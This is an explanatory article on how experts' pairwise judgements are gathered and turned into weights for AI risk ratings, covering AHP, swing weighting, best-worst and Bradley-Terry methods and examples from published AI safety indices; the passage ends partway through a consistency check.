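# Expert elicitation for weighting AI risk indicators: gathering pairwise judgements and handling disagreement

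## What weights do in an AI risk rating

An AI risk rating condenses many observations about an AI system, or about the company that builds it, into one score or grade. Regulators, investors and customers can then compare systems without reading the test reports. Someone has to decide how much weight each observation gets, and that decision can change which system gets the better rating.

An indicator is one measured or judged item that feeds into the rating, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its own safety rules). A weight is an indicator's share of the total score, and the weights in a group add up to 1. The composite score is the sum of each indicator's score multiplied by its weight:

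composite score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The scores must be put on a common scale before they are added. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual for national indices, lists several ways to do this. One of the most common, min-max scaling, subtracts the worst system's value from each value and divides the result by the difference between the best and worst values. If the weakest system blocks 50% of jailbreak attempts and the strongest blocks all of them, a system that blocks 95% scores (95 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.9, or 90 points out of 100.

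Here are two invented systems, with higher scores meaning safer:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 90 | 60 |
| Protection of personal data | 50 | 70 |
| Incident reporting | 40 | 80 |
| **Composite with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2** | **72** | **66** |
| **Composite with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4** | **54** | **72** |

Neither system changed between the last two rows. If data protection and incident reporting split the remaining weight equally, the systems tie when jailbreak resistance has a weight of 0.5. A gets the better rating above that weight, and B gets it below. Panel members who disagree over whether the weight should be 0.45 or 0.55 will therefore also disagree about which system is safer.

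A weight in a sum works as an exchange rate. If jailbreaks have a weight of 0.6 and data protection 0.2, a system that loses one point on jailbreaks can make it up with three points on data protection. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) points out that most people instead read weights as the importance of each indicator, and that this reading can be badly wrong. In its example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for about 78% of the variation in the total and each of the others for under 2%. Even if all three are rescaled to have the same variance, a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration gives each of them nearly three times the influence of publications on the total.

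If every leading AI model scores between 95 and 97 on a jailbreak test, the test will hardly separate them, however large its weight. Min-max scaling would stretch that two-point range across the whole scale and make a trivial difference look decisive. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices and found that stated weights hardly ever matched actual influence. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights would have produced the influence the developers had declared. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method that makes each indicator's share of the variation equal to its chosen weight, which helps only if the chosen weights are sound.

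How much the weights matter also depends on the data. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compares methods on ten fictitious countries with strong trade-offs between five indicators. Results from two methods that compute weights from the data had correlations of only about 0.55 with the simple average, while results from thirteen other methods had correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. Invented data cannot show how large the effect would be in a real rating. Still, the paper sensibly advises that where rankings are sensitive to the choice of method, index developers should ask whether a single score is justified and publish the separate scores beside it.

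### Importance, probability and severity

When an expert says that something "matters", it is easy to confuse importance, probability and severity. The importance of an indicator is how much it should count in the rating. The probability of a harm is how likely it is to happen within a given period, and its severity is how bad it would be if it did. Probability and severity describe events in the world, and people can in principle be right or wrong about them. Importance is partly a value judgement and depends on what the rating is for.

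The three can favour different weights. Offensive chatbot answers are common but mostly minor, while useful help with a biological weapon is much rarer but could kill a great many people. A rater may give a whistleblowing policy a large weight because it makes other failures easier to discover, even though the policy is not a harm and has no probability or severity of its own. Two experts who agree on every fact about these items could still choose different weights. An expert can also count severity twice by raising an indicator's weight for severity when its score already reflects how severe the harm is.

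Risk managers usually multiply probability by severity. A company can use both to state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve AI companies it examined had published a tolerance expressed fully in numbers. Without such figures, someone who wants one overall number mostly has to rely on judgements of how important each indicator is.

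One scoring method keeps all three quantities visible. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities. They rate likelihood (L) and impact (I) from 0 to 5, multiply them, rescale the product to between 0 and 1, and pass it through a curve, U = 1 − e^(−3LI), that rises steeply at first and then flattens. Only then do the weights come in:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

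C stands for the sensitivity of the setting, G for the level of oversight, T for technical exposure, E for exposure through deployment, and R for the risk left after safeguards.

Because U is a product and the final score is a sum, a likelihood of zero makes U zero but leaves the other five terms unchanged. "Feedback loop abuse" has a likelihood of 0 and an impact of 4, yet it scores 0.438, which the scheme classes as low risk rather than minimal. A score above zero makes some sense here, because the likelihood figure is a ranking by number of reported incidents. The paper's table records three incidents of this type, so a zero means "rarely reported". Readers would be misled if they took the likelihood for a probability or the final score for an expected harm.

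### Where the weights come from now

The best-known public rating of AI companies leaves most of its weights unstated. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, gives seven outside experts a file of evidence for each domain. The experts give each company one letter grade per domain, rather than a grade for each indicator, and not every expert grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averages the experts' grades for each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

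This procedure involves two sets of weights. Within a domain, each reviewer decides what counts most. The Future of Life Institute allows this so that experts can emphasise the aspects they consider most critical, but it concedes that this discretion is in tension with consistency between reviewers. Outsiders cannot work out which weights the reviewers used because individual grades are confidential. Across domains, the plain average gives each domain a weight of one sixth, which the institute does not explain in its account of its grading.

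When domains have equal weights, an indicator counts for more in a domain that has fewer of them. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one existential safety indicator would make up 4.2% of the overall score and one information sharing indicator 1.7%. Adding indicators to a domain reduces the weight of the others in it without anyone deciding that they matter less, as happened in the 2026 edition when current harms went from seven indicators to nine.

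Some rankings in the index would stay the same under almost any weights. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so only a very heavy weight on risk assessment, where OpenAI leads, could move it out of first place. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which score 0.88 and 0.87, is easier to change. Alibaba Cloud has the better governance grade, so a large enough weight on governance would put it ahead.

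Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, score twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and publish every weight. These frameworks are the policies in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Four dimensions count for 25% each: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The weights below that level differ. Within risk governance, for example, decision-making counts for 25% and transparency for 5%. A criterion's share of the total score is the product of the weights at each level. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short therefore counts for 20% of 65% of 25%, or about 3.3%. Telling the public what the company's risks are counts for about 0.4%.

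The authors chose these figures themselves, based on how important they judged each criterion to be for effective risk management. They give that general reason in their methodology section but do not justify the individual percentages, such as why transparency gets 5% rather than, say, 15%. The criteria have a firmer basis because they come from a framework that draws on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries.

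The top of this ranking is sensitive to the weights. Anthropic scores 26, 21, 41 and 49 on the four dimensions and OpenAI scores 32, 28, 38 and 35, so Anthropic leads by 34 to 33 at equal weights. If governance counted for 10% and the other three for 30% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.9 to 31.3. On these rounded scores, OpenAI takes the lead when the weight on governance falls below about 19%, not far from the 25% used in the rating. Any reader can run this check because the scores and weights are published in full.

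Muhammad and colleagues also chose the default weights in CORTEX themselves. They describe the weights as a balanced profile for general-purpose systems that face the public but are not critical to safety. The weight of 0.35 keeps likelihood and impact the largest single factor, and the weights of 0.15 each for governance and residual risk are meant to account for regulatory scrutiny and failures of control. These reasons explain the order of the weights but not their size. Muhammad and colleagues invite organisations to set their own weights, and they leave versions for healthcare and other sectors to future work.

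All 29 vulnerability groups in the main worked example belong to the same hypothetical chatbot, so C, G, T, E and R are identical for every group and together add the same 0.438 to each score. Changing the weights could move groups between "moderate" and "high" but could not change their order, as long as U kept some weight. The order would become sensitive to the weights if someone compared different systems, such as a hospital system and an office assistant.

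### Comparing two indicators at a time

None of these three ratings asked experts to compare indicators with one another. The usual direct method is to ask people for the weights themselves, for instance through "budget allocation", which Paruolo and colleagues describe as each expert dividing 100 tokens among the indicators. Pairwise comparison is the main alternative. The expert judges which of two indicators matters more and, in most methods, by how many times. The weights are then calculated from these judgements.

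Pairwise comparison comes from psychology, where Louis Leon Thurstone showed in 1927 how to build a numerical scale from simple choices between two items. Because people's impressions waver, two items are far apart on the scale if nearly everyone picks the same one, and close together if opinion splits evenly. Thurstone used the method to scale the seriousness of crimes, which has no natural unit. In the 1970s the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which an expert judges the ratio between two items on a scale from 1 to 9. Because the judgements are ratios, one person's answers are enough. AHP also arranges indicators in levels, so that experts compare only items in the same group.

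Comparing two indicators may be easier than giving one a weight directly, because an expert who gives an indicator 7% of the total has to keep all the others in mind. If an expert divides 100 tokens among 65 criteria, each gets about one and a half on average, and few people could defend the difference between one token and two. Comparisons also let the organisers check whether an expert's judgements are consistent. An expert who rates A twice as important as B, and B three times as important as C, should rate A six times as important as C. If the expert says two times instead, the organisers can ask about the inconsistency. Direct weights don't allow this check, because even a careless list of them is consistent with itself.

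Comparing every pair of n indicators takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, or 666 for the 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index. Comparing the six domains with each other, and indicators only within their own domain, reduces this to 129, which is still a long session for a busy expert. Pairwise comparison also doesn't close the gap between an indicator's weight and its influence on the rating. Experts asked "which matters more?" may interpret the question differently if they don't know that their answers will determine how much a gain in one score can offset a loss in another.

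From start to finish, the process runs as follows:

1. The organisers fix the list of indicators, arrange it in levels and choose the experts.
2. Each expert compares the indicators in each group two at a time.
3. The analysts enter each expert's answers in a comparison matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every indicator. They calculate weights from it and check how far the answers contradict each other.
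4. They combine the panel's answers, by averaging either the comparisons or the finished weights.
5. They measure how widely the experts disagree and report it with the result.
6. The experts see the panel's answers and may revise their own, after which the analysts repeat the calculations.
7. The analysts apply the weights to the indicator scores and recompute the rating with other plausible weights, including equal ones, to see whether the result holds.
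8. The organisers return to the experts when the technology or the evidence has changed enough to make the old judgements doubtful.

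## Choosing the experts and putting the questions

### Who sits on the panel

The choice of experts can determine which system gets the better rating. The invented systems A and B tie when jailbreak resistance has a weight of 0.5. Suppose every security researcher would give jailbreak resistance a weight of 0.6 and every privacy lawyer would give it 0.4. With ten researchers and five lawyers, the average is 0.53 and A gets the better rating. With five researchers and ten lawyers, the average is 0.47 and B does.

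Organisers usually choose experts by their experience or publications. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each needed either two years in a relevant job, for instance at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, rather than making pairwise comparisons. The study is still useful here because organisers of a panel that compares indicators face the same problem of deciding whom to recruit.

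Panels that make pairwise comparisons tend to be much smaller. *Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach* (Venugopal, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used five healthcare practitioners, six AI researchers and data scientists, and four policy experts, all with at least ten years' experience. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 16 experts in its first round and 15 in its second. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) used eight experts.

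There is no agreed minimum number of experts. Liao and colleagues cite a range of 15 to 50 for a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds. *Developing a digital health competency assessment framework for public health services* (Yao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a minimum of 12. A larger panel reduces the influence of chance. If experts' weights for an indicator have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of their average is about 0.035 for eight randomly chosen experts, 0.026 for 15 and 0.006 for 272. An average of 0.53 from 15 experts would then be little more than one standard error from 0.50, the tie between A and B.

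Those figures assume a random sample, and none of these panels was one. Saeri and colleagues emailed people in a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers, and approached people through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 members (40% of the panel) came through the public form and the networks, and nobody knows how many more people saw those invitations but didn't respond.

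Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts do. Their panel members also rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be especially concerned. However, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all members chose their top three concerns from the full list of 24 risks, and only twentieth when people who knew the subject rated its severity. The two questions differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that specialists are not always the most alarmed.

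Self-selection affects weights differently from probabilities. Weights are shares, so someone who thinks every risk is twice as bad as other people do will still give the same weights. But a particular worry shared by many volunteers will skew the weights. If most respondents are concerned about biological weapons, weight will move towards the misuse indicators, and a bigger panel recruited the same way will only make the skewed average look more precise.

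It therefore helps to check which groups are missing. In the first round, seven of the 16 experts consulted by Liao and colleagues worked in health management and policy, one in computer science and one in medical ethics. All were professionals, although one of the index's three main headings, user experience, represents the patient's point of view. It received a weight of 0.11, and patients might well have given it more. The research team that identified the experts included two people from the health chatbot industry, and one of the institutions behind the paper is ByteDance's health business, which has its own chatbot.

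Many Delphi studies report an "authority coefficient", calculated from the experts' own answers, to show that their experts are qualified. Liao and colleagues average a score for familiarity with the indicators (0.1 to 0.9) and a score for the grounds of the expert's judgement (up to 1.0), and treat 0.7 as high authority. An expert who claims only to be "generally familiar", which scores 0.5, can still reach 0.75 by claiming strong grounds of every kind. The panel's coefficient of 0.84 is therefore better evidence of the experts' confidence than of their knowledge.

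Pairwise comparison also demands broader knowledge than rating does, because an expert has to understand both indicators. Saeri and colleagues, who collected ratings, let members skip risks outside their field, which left between 34 and 163 raters for each risk. A specialist in biological weapons who knows little about data protection can compare two misuse indicators but has no good basis for comparing misuse with privacy. One solution is to have specialists compare the indicators within their domain and generalists compare the domains.

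### Counting the comparisons

The organisers start the questionnaire by arranging the indicators in levels, mainly to keep the number of questions down. Comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, because pairing each item with the n − 1 others counts every pair twice. Six items need 15 comparisons and 24 items need 276.

Saeri and colleagues used a list of 24 risks in seven domains, which contain 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 6 and 6 risks. A panel would need 21 pairwise comparisons between domains and 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 15 + 15 = 39 within them. The total is 60, compared with 276 if the panel compared every pair of risks directly, and the two largest domains account for half of the 60. Groups of equal size need fewer comparisons. *Decision Matrix for Prioritizing Generative AI Risks in Higher Education* ranks 24 risks under six criteria. With four risks under each, the total would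 be 15 + 6 × 6 = 51.

The drawback of this saving is that experts never compare indicators from different domains. In the health chatbot index, "hallucination" (statements the model has made up) comes under ethical compliance, with a weight of 0.070, while "generation of factually incorrect information" comes under medical compliance, with a weight of 0.089. The two overlap heavily, and together they make up 16% of the total, more than all of user experience. An expert who had to compare them directly would probably have noticed the overlap.

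Arranging items in levels doesn't always shorten the questionnaire enough. Md. Sum (2016), in *Formative Evaluation of Analytic Hierarchy Process as a Risk Prioritisation Tool*, asked ten risk managers in Kuala Lumpur to rank an insurance company's risks. The 24 risks, grouped under six headings, took 58 comparisons. One group met for four hours and the other for seven hours over two meetings. The managers found the method easy to follow and said that comparing pairs made them think harder than ranking the risks directly. But the repetition made them lose concentration, and some skipped questions or answered at random. The software couldn't produce a ranking because of the skipped questions.

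These comments come from ten people, with no comparison group, so they can't establish a safe maximum. Still, the health chatbot index needs 54 comparisons, and the AI Safety Index would need 129 even with its indicators split into domains. Md. Sum did not vary the order of the questions, but if attention fades, whichever domain comes last will get the least careful answers. Organisers can shuffle the domains for each expert so that the same indicators don't always come last, or spread the questions over several days.

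### The scale from 1 to 9

The labels below are the usual ones for Saaty's scale, as given in *Subjective weights*, part of the documentation for the decision-analysis program pymcdm. The last column shows the resulting weights if there are only two indicators.

| Answer | Label | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal importance | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 3 | Moderate importance | 0.75 and 0.25 |
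| 5 | Strong importance | 0.83 and 0.17 |
| 7 | Very strong importance | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 9 | Extreme importance | 0.90 and 0.10 |

The even numbers stand for judgements in between. If A scores 5 against B, then B scores 1/5 against A.

Many experts choose a verbal label and leave the analyst to convert it to a number, which is risky. Someone who calls jailbreak resistance "strongly" more important than incident reporting may not mean five times as important, but the calculation will use a five. The labels also vary between studies. Liao and colleagues describe 5 as "moderate to strong importance", so an expert with a strong preference might tick 6 or 7 on their questionnaire but 5 on one that labels 5 as "strong".

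Equal steps on the scale change the weights by unequal amounts. Going from 1 to 2 raises the larger weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while going from 8 to 9 raises it from 0.89 to 0.90. An expert who wants a split of 55 to 45 needs a ratio of 1.22, which is not on the scale. The upper limit of 9 can also force experts to contradict themselves. If A is five times as important as B, and B three times as important as C, then A should be 15 times as important as C, but the highest available answer is 9. Grouping indicators of roughly similar importance makes this less likely.

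It helps to show experts how their answers affect the weights. In Md. Sum's sessions, the screen showed the weights as bars that moved with each answer, so a manager who chose "strong" could see the effect immediately and reconsider.

### What "matters more" leaves open

The main objection to the usual AHP question is that it has no definite meaning. An expert asked whether jailbreak resistance matters more than data protection may compare their general importance, the worst harm that could follow if each failed, or the differences between current systems. A weight determines how many points gained on one indicator offset a point lost on another, so the expert has to know how much a point on each represents.

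A little algebra shows why. Suppose each percentage point on indicator i is worth kᵢ to the expert, so that a system's value is k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ. The rating rescales every indicator to run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. If Rᵢ is the distance between those levels and sᵢ the rescaled score, then xᵢ equals the worst level plus Rᵢsᵢ. Putting this into the sum gives a constant plus k₁R₁s₁ + k₂R₂s₂ + … + kₙRₙsₙ. The weight that reflects the expert's values is therefore:

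wᵢ = kᵢRᵢ / (k₁R₁ + k₂R₂ + … + kₙRₙ)

If an indicator's range is halved, its weight must fall relative to the others, even if the expert cares about the subject as much as before.

Swing weighting builds the range into the question. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, illustrates the idea with someone choosing from a shortlist of five cars. Price may be important to the buyer in general, but if the cars differ by only £200 it should have little weight in this choice. If they differ by £2,000, it should probably have more. For an AI rating, the procedure could go as follows:

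1. The organisers state the worst and best level of every indicator.
2. The expert imagines a system at the worst level on everything and chooses the one indicator to raise to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points.
3. The expert gives each other swing points in proportion. One that is half as valuable gets 50.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total.

Here is an invented set of answers:

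| Swing | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked: 50% to 100% | 100 | 0.50 |
| Attempts to extract personal data blocked: 60% to 90% | 60 | 0.30 |
| Serious incidents reported on time: 20% to 80% | 40 | 0.20 |

A year later, suppose all the systems block between 95% and 97% of jailbreak attempts and the other ranges are the same. The jailbreak swing is now two percentage points wide instead of 50. If every percentage point is worth the same, the swing deserves a score of 4 instead of 100, and its weight falls from 0.50 to 0.04. An expert may reasonably give it 15 or 20 instead, on the grounds that the last few percentage points are worth more than the earlier ones because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Either way, the expert has to think about the actual difference, whereas someone asked only "which matters more?" could give the same answer in both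 years.

For groups, the manual suggests that participants write down their points privately, reveal them together and hear from those with the highest and lowest numbers. The decision maker, or a few participants with a broad view, then set the final weight. This is quick, but it lets a small part of the panel make the final decision. The manual acknowledges that whose preferences count is ultimately a political question.

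Defenders of AHP reply that experts can learn the ranges by working from the bottom up, comparing the systems on each indicator before they compare the indicators. By then, they have seen how much the systems differ. But *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that AHP weights responded significantly less to changes in range than swing weights did, and concluded that the bottom-up approach might not solve the problem. Swing weighting doesn't fully solve it either, because people tend to adjust their weights too little when a range changes.

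A better defence is that the wording is at fault, not the use of pairs. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) had each participant use five weighting methods, including versions of AHP and swing weighting, and they point out that all five can follow the same theory of value. An AHP questionnaire can include the question "Which would reduce risk more, raising blocked jailbreaks from 50% to 100% or blocked data extraction from 60% to 90%, and how many times more?" This wording gives the question a definite meaning and keeps the consistency check.

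Fixed end points make the weights easier to maintain. The manual suggests setting the ends of a scale at the lowest acceptable and best feasible levels, rather than at the worst and best systems in the current group. If the jailbreak scale always runs from 50% to 100%, the weight can stay at 0.50, and the gap between 95% and 97% adds only 0.02 to the composite. The three indicators have the same relative influence as they would if the range shrank and the weight fell to 0.04. Publishing the larger weight also makes readers less likely to conclude that the raters don't care about jailbreaks.

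### Asking for less

The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei introduced in 2015, reduces the number of questions by using two indicators as reference points. The expert picks the most and the least important indicators in a group. The expert then compares the most important with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important, usually on the 1 to 9 scale. For n indicators, that makes two sets of n − 1 comparisons. The comparison between the most and the least important appears in both sets, so the total is 2n − 3. The analyst then chooses the weights that minimise the largest gap between a ratio of weights and the expert's corresponding answer.

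The saving is large for long lists but modest once the indicators are in levels:

| List | All pairs | Pairs within levels | Best-worst, one list | Best-worst within levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risks rated by Saeri and colleagues' panel | 276 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| 28 health chatbot indicators | 378 | 54 | 53 | 44 |

Experts' answers can still be checked for contradictions, because multiplying the two answers that involve a middle indicator should give the answer for top against bottom. But every check uses the top-against-bottom answer, so a careless answer there affects them all. In *Fuzzy best-worst method for analysing the threats of AI in education*, Mamites (2026) applied the method to AI risk at a state university in the Philippines, using a "fuzzy" version that allows for vagueness in the answers. Threats related to the knowledge-based implementation of AI ranked highest.

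Organisers can also drop the numbers and only ask which of two items is worse. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a scale. In the form given by Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, each item has a positive strength s, and the probability that item i wins against item j is:

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If A and B are the only two items and 12 of 15 experts say that A is worse, the best estimate is that A's strength is four times B's. Dividing each strength by the sum of the two gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With more items, a computer searches for the strengths that make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

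The ratio of four comes entirely from how the experts split, since nobody said "four times". If all 15 experts thought A was slightly worse than B, all 15 would choose A, and the estimated ratio would be infinite. According to Yamasaki, this cannot happen if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has won at least once against an item in the other. A panel that agrees too closely can fail to meet this condition. This is a serious limitation for importance weights, because unanimous agreement on a small difference gives the same result as unanimous agreement on a huge one.

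The model is better justified when the question is about an event. In *A Paired Comparison Experiment for Gathering Expert Judgment*, Mazzuchi, Linzey and Bruning (2007) used it to estimate how often aircraft wiring fails. Failure depends on 13 factors, including wire thickness, vibration and exposure to fluids. By their count, these factors can combine into 995,328 environments, far too many for the sparse failure records to cover. They brought 14 experts together for a one-day workshop and chose 15 realistic environments for them to compare.

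The experts answered 105 questions on broken conductors and 105 on short circuits. For each question, they saw two environments side by side, with the differences shaded, and judged in which one a wire would fail sooner. If wires fail at constant rates, the chance that a wire in environment i fails before one in environment j is hᵢ / (hᵢ + hⱼ), where h is the failure rate. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with failure rates as strengths. The model treats each answer as if the expert had watched both wires and reported which failed first.

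Mazzuchi and colleagues then looked for circular answers, in which an expert rates the first environment worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. They excluded experts whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Three experts failed this test for both short circuits and broken conductors, and two more failed it for broken conductors only, which left 11 experts for short circuits and nine for broken conductors. That five of the 14 aviation specialists failed at least once suggests that asking 210 questions can produce unusable answers even when each question is simple.

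A statistical test on the remaining answers did not reject the model. For broken conductors, the worst environment, which was the only one of the 15 with a splice, had an estimated rate about 33 times that of the best. The estimates were imprecise. The worst environment's relative rate was 0.265, with 90% bounds of 0.150 and 0.420. The method gives only relative rates, so the team needed real data for at least one environment to convert them into failures per hour, and it had not finished that calculation. A set of weights would not need this step, because only the ratios matter. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, used the results of a workshop of this kind when developing its wiring risk tool.

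A second questionnaire at the same workshop asked by what factor the risk would change if one feature changed, for example if a large bundle of wires became a medium one. This is close to a swing question, since it names the starting point and the end point. The experts mostly agreed on how much protecting the bundle affects the risk of broken conductors, but disagreed considerably on how much wire thickness affects the risk of short circuits.

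The Bradley-Terry model is also practical for a long list because no expert has to answer every question. If 15 experts each judged 60 of the 276 pairs from a list of 24 risks, every pair could get at least three answers. The organisers would get weights for the whole panel, but they would have too little information to calculate reliable weights for each expert and see who disagrees with whom.

### Two questionnaires about AI systems

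Bitton and colleagues' study predates ChatGPT, and its list of threats is mostly of historical interest, but its questionnaire is unusually clear. They wanted to score the severity of attacks on machine-learning systems, such as corrupting the training data or copying a model by sending it many queries. They grouped the features of an attack under four headings: what the attacker needs to have or know, the attack's impact, its complexity and its performance. Experts answered the questionnaire in a spreadsheet. In one question, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get access to data similar to the training data or to gain the ability to manipulate what a sensor records, and they rated how much harder on a nine-level scale.

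Asking which of two things is "harder to obtain" is much more definite than asking which is "more important", because two experts who disagree can argue about how attackers work. The spreadsheet also calculated a consistency ratio, a measure of how far an expert's answers contradict each other, while the expert was answering. Anyone above the usual limit of 0.1 had to revise their answers. All eight experts eventually passed, though this may partly show that people can adjust their answers until a warning goes away. Agreement between the experts was 0.75 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and Bitton and colleagues averaged the experts' weights.

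The experts gave the most weight to what the attacker needs and less to the attack's impact. Attacks that require only query access to a model therefore scored as the most severe. Poisoning the training data scored fairly low despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training set. A company could easily misread the score, because it is called severity but depends heavily on how easy an attack is, which is closer to probability. A developer that trains on text from the open internet, where anyone can write, would have good reason to rank poisoning higher.

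Liao and colleagues used a Delphi study to select indicators for health chatbots and AHP to weight them. They began with 44 indicators on three levels, and the experts rated each from 1 to 5 on importance, feasibility and sensitivity (how much it would affect the result). An indicator needed a mean of at least 3.5 and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.25 to stay in.

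In practice these thresholds did not determine which indicators the researchers kept. Every indicator passed the first, and they kept all six that failed the second for another round. The seven they removed had passed both. One of these, data and system security, had a mean importance of 4.94 out of 5, but the team dropped it because it belonged to the underlying model and was not a main focus of the assessment. There may be good reasons for such decisions, and the paper says the team would take comments and discussion into account. But removing an indicator gives it a weight of zero, so the team's discussion affected the weight of data and system security more than any comparison the experts made afterwards.

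After adding one indicator and holding a second round, the team had 28 indicators at the lowest level, grouped under seven headings, which were in turn grouped under three main ones. The experts then compared them on Saaty's scale. The software adjusted the answers automatically where they were too inconsistent. Ethics and compliance got a weight of 0.48, the ability to give health consultations 0.41 and user experience 0.11.

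The same panel had just rated these three headings for importance, which allows a rare comparison between the two kinds of question:

| Heading | Mean importance rating (out of 5) | Weight if proportional to the rating | Weight from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and compliance | 4.93 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Health consultation | 4.87 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| User experience | 4.67 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

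The three are practically equal on the ratings, but in the comparisons ethics counts for more than four times as much as user experience. Ratings bunch at the top because an expert can call everything "very important", while in a comparison the expert has to choose. The comparisons may also exaggerate the differences, because the first step on Saaty's scale already doubles the ratio. The two columns of weights would produce quite different scores for the same chatbot, and the data don't show which is closer to what the experts would want if they saw the consequences.

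### Matrices that no expert filled in

Some published comparison matrices are derived from ratings of individual indicators instead of direct comparisons between them. Yao and colleagues, for example, built an index of how well people can use digital tools to look after their health. The index doesn't rate AI, but it combines Delphi and AHP in the same way as the health chatbot index. Their 15 experts rated each indicator's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated the matrix from the differences between the average ratings and ran it through AHP software.

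Health literacy and information literacy each have a weight of 0.4545, and digital competency has 0.0909, a ratio of exactly 5 to 5 to 1. Nobody had asked the experts to judge whether the first two were five times as important as the third, but a reader would naturally assume that they had made that judgement, because the result looks like any other set of AHP weights.

The factor of five depends on how the researchers convert a gap between ratings into a number on Saaty's scale. There is no natural way to do this, so the same expert answers can produce different numbers. In the health chatbot ratings, ethics scored 4.93 and user experience 4.67. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 1.06. Starting at 1 and adding one step for every tenth of a point converts the gap of 0.26 to about 4, while adding one step for every twentieth of a point converts it to about 6.

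The consistency check also loses its purpose, because a matrix calculated from a single list of averages has almost no contradictions, and those it has come from rounding. Most of the consistency ratios that Yao and colleagues report are exactly zero, which would be remarkable if people had made the comparisons. A low ratio is then evidence that the arithmetic worked, but not that the experts thought carefully.

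Index developers can reasonably base weights on average ratings, as long as they say so and show how they converted the ratings into weights. Readers can usually tell which method the developers used by checking the question they put to the experts. If the developers only asked "how important is this indicator?", the experts made no pairwise comparisons, even if the matrix is labelled as pairwise in the method section.

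## From one expert's comparisons to weights

### The comparison matrix

The analyst enters the expert's answers in the comparison matrix. The entry in row i and column j, written aᵢⱼ, is how many times as important item i is as item j. The diagonal contains only 1s, and each entry is the reciprocal of its mirror image, aⱼᵢ = 1/aᵢⱼ, so the expert only has to supply the numbers on one side of the diagonal.

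Chen, Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *A Novel Artificial General Intelligence Security Evaluation Scheme*, published several such matrices. Their scheme, AGISE, rates the security of AI models and comes from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and from Southeast University. It has 17 indicators under four types of risk, which takes 38 comparisons. These are the comparisons between the four types:

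| | Network security | Model reliability | Service security | Data security and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network security** | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| **Model reliability** | 1/7 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| **Service security** | 1/3 | 5 | 1 | 1/4 |
| **Data security and privacy** | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the numbers to "expert evaluation" but don't say how many experts took part or how they reached a single set of answers. The arithmetic is the same as for one person. They also say the matrix reflects the frequency and influence of each item, so the experts may have been judging something close to probability and severity when they rated importance.

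A matrix is consistent if aᵢⱼ × aⱼₖ = aᵢₖ for every three items, but this one is inconsistent. The expert rated network security 7 times as important as model reliability, and service security 5 times as important as model reliability. Network security should then be 7/5 = 1.4 times as important as service security, but the entry is 3. The expert also rated network and data security equally important, and data security 4 times as important as service security, which implies a ratio of 4.

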